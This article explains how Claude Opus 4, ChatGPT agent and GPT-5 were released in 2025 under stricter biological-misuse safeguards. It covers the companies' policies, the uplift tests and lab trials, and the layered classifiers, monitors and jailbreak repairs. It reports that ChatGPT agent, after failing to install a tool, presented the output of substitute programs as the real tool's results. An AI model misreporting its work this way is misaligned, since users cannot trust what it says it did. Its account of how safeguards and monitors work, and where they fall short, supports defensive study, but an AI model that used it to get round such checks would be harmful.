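# The First AI Models Released Under Elevated Biological-Misuse Safeguards: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

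## The three releases and the policies that triggered extra protection

Between May and August 2025, two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, released three systems under stricter protections against biological misuse than either company had applied to a model before. Anthropic first released Claude Opus 4, a large language model. OpenAI then released ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on the web for its user, followed by GPT-5, a new family of models for ChatGPT. Both companies had tested whether their systems could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. They had not shown that the systems could, but they were unable to rule it out and released them with extra safeguards.

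### Hosted models and their misuse

All three systems are hosted models, which people can reach only through servers run by the developer or a partner. The developer can therefore check inputs, withhold outputs and close accounts. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without these protections and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might be unable to pass their own tests if it released the weights. Developers of hosted models therefore have to protect the weights from theft as well as guard against misuse by their own users.

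The oldest protection against misuse is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to help anyway. Most jailbreaks are narrow, and one that works on one question fails on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, and both companies built their defenses mainly against this kind. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new measures, explains that biosecurity specialists had told the company that making a biological weapon takes a long time and a lot of skill, and that attempts often fail. A model would therefore add to the danger mostly by helping repeatedly throughout the project, and a person who needs a new jailbreak for every question will not get that much help. For the same reason, Anthropic did not set out to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical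 formula of a nerve agent.

The danger of a model's answer depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. Refusals make uplift hard to measure because they don't show whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. Anthropic's policy requires such tests on the assumption that someone may jailbreak the model or steal its weights. OpenAI also runs such tests and treats the results as a lower bound, since attackers may later find better ways to elicit the model's abilities.

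### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023. The version that governed Claude Opus 4 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. In it, Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy pairs capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

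The relevant threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do that sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as much. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that can substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states.

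Every earlier Claude model had run under the baseline, ASL-2, which already required Anthropic to publish a description of each significant new model, enforce a usage policy, train its models to refuse harmful requests, and monitor automatically for misuse. Anthropic also had to filter the data that customers supplied for fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) and pay a bounty for reports of universal jailbreaks. For security, ASL-2 required a system that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers, with measures including visitor logs in the offices and limits on where copies of the model weights could be stored.

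ASL-3 is designed for more determined attackers. Anthropic must show that its deployed system is "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, partly through red-teaming, in which people attack the system with permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic must also protect the model's weights from criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard does not require protection against state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or against the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources.

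The rule that decided Claude Opus 4's case puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. To keep a model at ASL-2, the company must show that the model is far enough below the threshold. This requires mapping the likely routes to harm, finding strong evidence in tests that the model lacks the relevant skills, seriously trying to draw those skills out, and forecasting how much the model might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must "act as though" the model has crossed the threshold, apply ASL-3, and then check that the model does not need ASL-4. According to a footnote, there could be a substantial period in which no one can show either that models are close to the threshold or that they are far enough below it.

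### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The 15 April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, much the same person as in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a model can reach High even if rival chatbots already offer the same help. The next level, Critical, is for models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Neither level covers nuclear or radiological weapons, whose risks OpenAI only studies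 for now, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers all four kinds of weapon.

OpenAI may release a model with High capability only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and with matching security controls. When it announced the new version of the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the standard so vague that it would fit any level of danger equally well. The objection is largely right about the wording. OpenAI commits to setting an effectiveness target for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figure. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards together are sufficient, and top management can accept or reject its recommendations.

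The same committee judges capability. It weighs a report on automated tests, each with a score set beforehand as a warning sign, along with any other evidence. Among other steps, the committee can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's rule that a model counts as having crossed the threshold if it cannot be cleared, so OpenAI could take that precaution but did not have to. The closest provision is OpenAI's commitment to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross the threshold, even before a formal finding.

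### May to August 2025

Anthropic judged its previous release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, but noticed some improvement on tests that stand in for weapons work. It then decided to put the stricter protections on its next frontier model even if it had not established that the model needed them, partly to be ready in time and partly to start learning from mistakes.

Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day but kept it at ASL-2, a less strict standard than the one it applied to Opus 4, because Sonnet 4's gains were more modest and did not approach the level of concern.

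Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of its decision. In the report, it wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, and its policy required ASL-3 in that case. In the shorter announcement, it stressed instead that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard as a precaution, even if it wasn't sure the model needed it. Anthropic added that it was still testing Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

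OpenAI had faced the same question in April, when it launched its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any category. On 17 July, the company launched ChatGPT agent, which combined an existing tool for long research tasks with another for operating a web browser. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the model's testing and safeguards, states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the launch as High anyway. It argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp", and that gains that each look minor can add up to crossing the threshold without any one release appearing to cross it.

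GPT-5 followed on 7 August. It includes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI applied the High label to gpt-5-thinking, including its "pro" setting, which uses more computing power on each answer. The company also extended the protections to the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini.

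| Date (2025) | Release | Under the stricter protections | Not listed as covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | The whole product | None |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking, with its pro setting, and gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini, gpt-5-thinking-nano |

GPT-5 was also the first model with a High label that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own products. OpenAI deals directly with each ChatGPT user, but an API account may belong to a business with its own customers. OpenAI acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a suspicious request comes from the developer or from one of those customers.

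### "Treated as" and "found to be"

None of the three releases was based on a finding that the model had High capability or had passed CBRN-3. Such a finding would mean that a novice could use the model to do something dangerous that was previously out of reach. When a company treats a model as High without that finding, it is saying what it doesn't know about the model and how it plans to respond. The safeguards can be the same with or without the finding, but the label is poor evidence of what the model can do.

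OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking remained on the cusp of the High threshold, and that it had applied the High label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later, stronger updates. Outside testers found the model roughly level with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. The different labels therefore don't show that GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3.

This kind of precaution has merit because tests of dangerous abilities are slow and hard to interpret, and a company that waited for proof might get it too late. But it also lets a developer go a long time without stating what its models can do. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, published in August 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High in biology, and Anthropic has used the same verb for Claude Sonnet 5.5 under a renamed threshold.

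The decisions changed the basis of the companies' safety claims. Until 2025 a developer could argue that its models were too weak to matter, and OpenAI had written in April that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence. A developer could no longer make that argument once it could not rule out the dangerous ability. *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, described OpenAI's safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time. If they failed, the company could not count on the model being too weak to cause harm.

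### The press

Coverage of Claude Opus 4 mostly repeated Anthropic's description of the stricter safeguards as precautionary. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards* did so and noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was exempt. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was blunter. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, he told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. The article also criticized Anthropic because it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition.

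Press coverage of ChatGPT agent often lost the distinction between treating a model as High and classifying it as High. Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid …* (2025), said that OpenAI had "classified" the product as High and that this meant it could give novices meaningful assistance. Further down, it quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who said that the company could not be sure of that, but that a release without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* used the stronger phrase "officially classified". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept OpenAI's word "treating" in its text, which was more careful than its headline.

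*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the specialist newsletter Transformer, focused mainly on who had applied the label. It credited OpenAI with taking precautions but objected that the public was depending on the "good graces" of AI companies. A week earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 with no safety information, and other developers were still publishing the weights of powerful models for anyone to download.

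## Tests of what the models knew about biology

Both companies based their decisions on written and computer-based tests that involved no work with cells or viruses. Such tests are better at showing that a model is harmless than that it is dangerous, because a model that does well on them may still be of little use in a laboratory. Anthropic designed most of its own as "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that does badly on one lacks something an attacker would need. To show that a model is dangerous, Anthropic would need harder tests, usually trials in which people attempt the work with the model's help.

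### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's closest equivalent to such a trial was a planning exercise, described in the system card for the two models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while two other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% on average, and both Claude groups scored higher.

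| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, average score | 63% | 42% | None for the score alone |
| Planning trial, multiple of the control group's score | 2.53 | 1.70 | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Safe below 0.50, dangerous above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.635 | Safe below 0.50, dangerous above 0.80 |
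| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The group using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8 times. But that threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus group's score, which Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way. The company judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4 did little better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 1.53 times the control score under the same rubric, although the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the final one.

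Every participant made critical errors, including those with access to Claude Opus 4. The groups were also tiny, and someone with a good plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon. Anthropic called written trials much weaker substitutes for real attempts, because they don't test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by the independent research group Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper threshold, five times the control score of 25%, would be 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold in this trial, however dangerous it was. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether a score above 100% was possible.

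Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned versions of the models with and without refusals over three days. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain steps toward making a weapon. They saw some improvement in Claude Sonnet 4 too, but not enough to matter. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The most worrying result came from the two long virology tasks, which test whether a model working with software tools can complete the design work and laboratory instructions for obtaining a dangerous virus. On one of them, Claude Opus 4's best score in five attempts passed the threshold Anthropic had set for concluding that the danger was present. Anthropic said only that the results increased its concern. The improvement came mainly from computer-based design work and much less from the laboratory instructions, so it is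 weaker evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

Other tests showed little difference between the two models. Both did slightly worse on the weapons questions than older Claude models, which had scored 18 out of 33, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. On a set of difficult virology questions with images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1%, so the test could no longer rule out risk. When asked to design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety screening, no model produced a design that both worked and escaped detection.

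The case for treating the two models differently therefore rests on the planning trial, the long tasks and Deloitte's judgment. All three support it, and their agreement strengthens it somewhat, but none shows how much real danger Claude Opus 4 added. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. It was also unsure how much of a barrier the need for hands-on skill is, because some of the experts it surveyed thought others overstated it. The company had begun funding longer studies to find out.

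The evidence was also almost entirely about biology, although the threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on British and American government institutes for those. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results.

### ChatGPT agent

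OpenAI relied on sets of questions and on the opinions of experts who used the model, and did not run a trial like Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

OpenAI tested a helpful-only ChatGPT agent on 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and it did no better than earlier models. All of the models beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which is much older and was never labeled High. Beating that average is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached High.

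A second set, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures with errors added. Each question describes what went wrong, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier model but below the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus (54%). In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 with web access, which would have put it just above the median expert. OpenAI later lowered that score after doing more to exclude answers that the model could look up.

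OpenAI also tested tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from colleagues or by doing the work themselves. Every model it tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Because the questions were multiple choice, a model can correctly identify what a failing experiment usually means without being able to teach someone the manual skills to do it properly.

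Eight staff members at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They found it roughly level with o3 except on tasks that reward searching through many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on finding the right publications, the agent got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5. This overstates the gap because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ten questions is also a very small sample. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 tended to miss.

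Better search could still help an attacker. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the model and found that it cited obscure papers more accurately than earlier models did. It could also handle several connected tasks in one request. But when it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's results, an error a novice could easily miss.

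OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist at answering questions and giving advice, but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. The experts expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's wrong details could set back even "semi-experienced actors" by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these obstacles.

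These ratings are informed opinion, and there was no control group to show how far the experts would have got with a search engine. The experts could also recognize a bad answer, which novices often can't. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so a score of 7.7 from experts is weak evidence of whether the model had reached that threshold.

### GPT-5 and the argument from small steps

For GPT-5, SecureBio ran its question sets ten times on each model and compared the results with o3, Grok 4 and human experts. OpenAI published these averages in the system card:

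| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 42.0% | Not given | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | Not given |

SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking was about as capable as o3. Results on longer tasks were consistent with this. The helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830 on a virology design task. On a test of writing instructions for a laboratory robot, GPT-5 scored 0.15, below the 0.22 of both o3 and the human baseline.

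OpenAI's own test results were consistent with this. The company had asked scientists for 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, with three troubleshooting questions about each. gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3 on these questions. ChatGPT agent still scored highest on ProtocolQA, and o3 on tacit knowledge.

These figures show a problem with OpenAI's July argument that small gains add up. The argument is a sensible warning, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one could approve a very dangerous model after a series of small gains. ChatGPT agent had also made such a gain, since it searched the literature better than o3 did.

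If gpt-5-thinking knew about as much biology as o3, then small improvements had not moved it beyond o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. Either o3 was already close enough to High in April to warrant the precaution, or the argument from small improvements did not justify applying it to GPT-5 in August. The first option fits OpenAI's statement that its earlier models were "on the cusp". OpenAI's other reason for the GPT-5 label, preparing for stronger models, does not depend on these scores.

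On the human pathogen questions, the normal gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7%, but the helpful-only version scored 42.9%. The finished Claude models also beat the versions without refusals on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks. Removing refusals can evidently reduce a model's ability, so a helpful-only score may understate what an attacker could get from the released model with a good jailbreak.

### Novices in a laboratory

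The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial involved 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The listed models included Claude Opus 4 throughout the trial and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, but not ChatGPT agent.

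Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody gave them procedures or taught them to use the equipment. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Only 4 of 77 participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and succeeded about six days earlier. The gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but reached it among participants who attended nearly every session.

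The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more AI users than internet users. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* described this as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

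Many specialists had expected a larger effect. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They also thought that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, which is well above the 2025 result.

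The low completion rates make the main result much less reassuring than it sounds. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project, but might have more time and determination.

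Some participants also made poor use of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells.

### Hands, advice and robots

Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the results worse. Only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, so the study is better evidence about models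 of that period than about any one of the three releases.

One possible explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that a chatbot can't teach. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. A later analysis of the Active Site trial found that bad advice also contributed to the gap.

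For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' chats and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with a choice of materials that people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 AI users as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used materials that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

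The success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, which makes a lack of hand skills look like a smaller obstacle than before. This figure may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models' mistakes clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much later models can help a novice.

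Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or a chatbot, but hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence in eight weeks.

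Robots could do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks like those SecureBio had used for GPT-5, and every agent beat the median expert on every task. In three laboratory experiments, a robot correctly assembled harmless pieces of DNA by following instructions written by o4-mini, a model OpenAI had placed below High. A person would still need access to such a robot, and assembling DNA is only one part of making a virus.

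### Whether the precaution was warranted

Soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI reviewed the tests that eight AI companies had published. It did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests had barely examined two physical obstacles that sceptics had pointed to, the need for hands-on skill and for access to a working laboratory. Epoch AI still thought that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3, because the tests were too weak to rule out the danger.

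The Active Site trial later supplied some of the missing evidence, which supports the sceptics. Novices who used these models for eight weeks without classifiers did not become capable virologists. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The result also makes it more likely that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were below their companies' thresholds when they were released.

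But it probably would not have been enough to clear them, because a trial that could easily miss a doubling of the odds does not show that a model is far enough below Anthropic's threshold. The trial also did not cover people with some training, the group OpenAI's experts thought would benefit most.

The companies could not have waited for the trial. Active Site published the results in February 2026, six months after the last of the three releases. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore proposed running such trials about twice a year alongside the quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. He limited the proposal to releases that a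 company can at least partly reverse. A developer can tighten the protections on a hosted model if a later trial shows it is more dangerous than expected, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

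## The protections placed around the models

Neither company could show that its models were harmless, so both built their protections in layers. A dangerous request that got past one check might still be stopped by another. To see how the two systems differ, suppose a user asks each for detailed help with one step in making a dangerous virus.

### A request to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, like its earlier models, to refuse such requests, but did not expect refusals to stop a determined user. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that widely known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models of the time.

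The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are themselves language models. They read the user's messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. A user can disguise the purpose of a question, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information, so checking the output can catch requests that looked innocent. In October 2024, Anthropic planned for the output classifier to update its score as Claude writes, so that the system could cut off a dangerous answer partway through while adding little delay for other users.

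Anthropic calls these models Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written "constitution". (This is separate from the principles, also called a constitution, that guide Claude's general behavior.) The document divides possible uses of Claude into three groups:

- prohibited uses
- borderline uses, which may be legitimate but could also help someone make a weapon
- clearly permitted uses

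Anthropic used the constitution to generate artificial questions and answers of each kind. It then fine-tuned language models on these examples to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones. With this method, the company does not have to collect thousands of real attempts to make a weapon, and it can change what the classifiers block by editing the constitution and generating new examples. The borderline group matters because ordinary microbiology and weapons work share much of their vocabulary, so a classifier that only recognized alarming words would block a lot of ordinary science.

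At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic noted this in a footnote and said it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. In the meantime, the main protections against requests for help with chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons were Claude's refusals and the older ASL-2 measures. Anthropic nevertheless stated that its protections met the ASL-3 standard for the model's CBRN capabilities as a whole. The technique can be used beyond biology, since Anthropic had trained an earlier version to block questions about chemical weapons and invited the public to try to bypass it.

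The narrow scope had advantages. Classifiers that screen for fewer things block fewer legitimate requests, and Anthropic expected that fewer people would look for jailbreaks if the classifiers rarely blocked their requests. Anthropic could also exempt vetted customers whose work the classifiers would otherwise interfere with.

### Finding and repairing what the classifiers miss

Anthropic's remaining layers are meant to alert it when a user does get a dangerous answer. Offline monitors scan conversations afterward. Because nobody is waiting for them, they can be larger and slower than the real-time classifiers and can catch things the classifiers missed. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often dangerous answers get through, find new jailbreaks, and count false positives. But they can't take back an answer the user has already read, and privacy rules and data-storage limits restrict what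 they can examine.

Anthropic's October 2024 plans included using a small, cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one for a closer look, which would keep monitoring costs down. OpenAI later used a similar arrangement for its real-time checks.

Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to Claude. A key stolen from an exempt customer would be especially useful to an attacker, because the classifiers might not restrict answers to requests made with it. Anthropic also pays a bounty to researchers who report universal jailbreaks.

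When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations on the attack, then train a new classifier on them so that it also blocks similar attempts. According to Anthropic, creating the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, but deploying it can take days. The company expected to complete many such repairs in one to ten days. Fixing a more basic weakness could take weeks or months, because Anthropic might have to develop a new kind of defense.

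How quickly Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends partly on whether it is public, how good the resulting answers are, and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate use. A jailbreak could therefore keep working for days after Anthropic learned of it, in addition to the time it went unnoticed. This delay is easier to accept if an attacker needs help for weeks or months, as Anthropic and OpenAI both assumed, than if a single afternoon is enough.

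Claude is also available through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic said the real-time classifiers work the same way there, but offline monitoring and repairs differ in some technical details.

### A request to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI based its safeguards on an analysis of how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. Working with outside biosecurity experts, it identified the steps involved and where an AI model could help. It paid most attention to "critical" steps, which many kinds of attackers would have to take and in which AI could play a central part. The company prepared for expert attackers as well as novices, although its High threshold concerns only novices.

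OpenAI sorted biological information into three main categories. The middle category is the hardest to handle because it covers "dual-use" work, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

| Category | What it includes | How the model should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as hiding a dangerous DNA order from safety screening | Refuse |
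| High-risk dual use | Help that would make a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or releasing a biological agent that can reproduce | Give no detailed instructions |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work or obtain materials | Explain in general terms |

High-risk dual use includes work on vaccines and medicines. OpenAI therefore withholds some information from everyone because of what a few people might do with it. Anthropic instead uses its borderline group to help train the classifiers to separate harmful exchanges from permitted ones.

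OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to follow these rules, so a user who asks for help with a virus should get either a refusal or a general answer. OpenAI also screens all of the agent's traffic with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, the content goes to the monitor, a reasoning model that categorizes the agent's response and determines whether the user may see it. Most conversations have nothing to do with biology, so OpenAI can run the slower monitor on only the small share that do.

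These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking the tool calls matters because the agent could do much of a harmful task before it writes an answer.

OpenAI also bans users who try to create a biological threat. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, help decide whether the user is making such an attempt. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. These measures make experimenting with jailbreaks riskier, since each failed attempt may draw attention to the account.

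A separate team at OpenAI repairs weaknesses that it learns of from social media, a bounty program and the company's own traffic. The team checks whether it can reproduce each jailbreak and whether the automated systems missed it. It can then patch those systems, revise the rules or ask for the model to be retrained. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not publish how long it expected these repairs to take.

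### GPT-5 and its API

OpenAI used the same topic classifier and monitor for GPT-5's two protected reasoning models and did not test them again. It did change the models' training, because the choice between helping and refusing depends heavily on the user's intentions, which the user can hide. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", which are as helpful as possible without including dangerous detail. If a user asks about the virus, the model might explain the general science and leave out the laboratory procedure. This suits dual-use questions, because an answer without the dangerous details is fairly safe whoever reads it.

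The API needed further controls because cutting off a business over one customer's requests could also cut off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI introduced a field, safety_identifier, that lets developers indicate which of their users sent a request. The field was optional at first, but if a developer's account repeatedly sent requests for harmful biological information, OpenAI would recommend using it and could withdraw access to the protected models if the developer declined.

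The field lets OpenAI act against one user without blocking the others. OpenAI may hold back a flagged user's answers until the monitor has checked them, or it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer if something dangerous appears. The second method is faster for the user, but some of the text may arrive before the interruption. After a review, OpenAI can reject all further requests from that user.

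These measures depend on honest developers who can tell their users apart, so OpenAI also looks for signs that a developer is trying to get around the protections. It can delay answers, have staff review the account, or suspend it. It may also ask developers for identity or payment information and restrict those who do not provide it.

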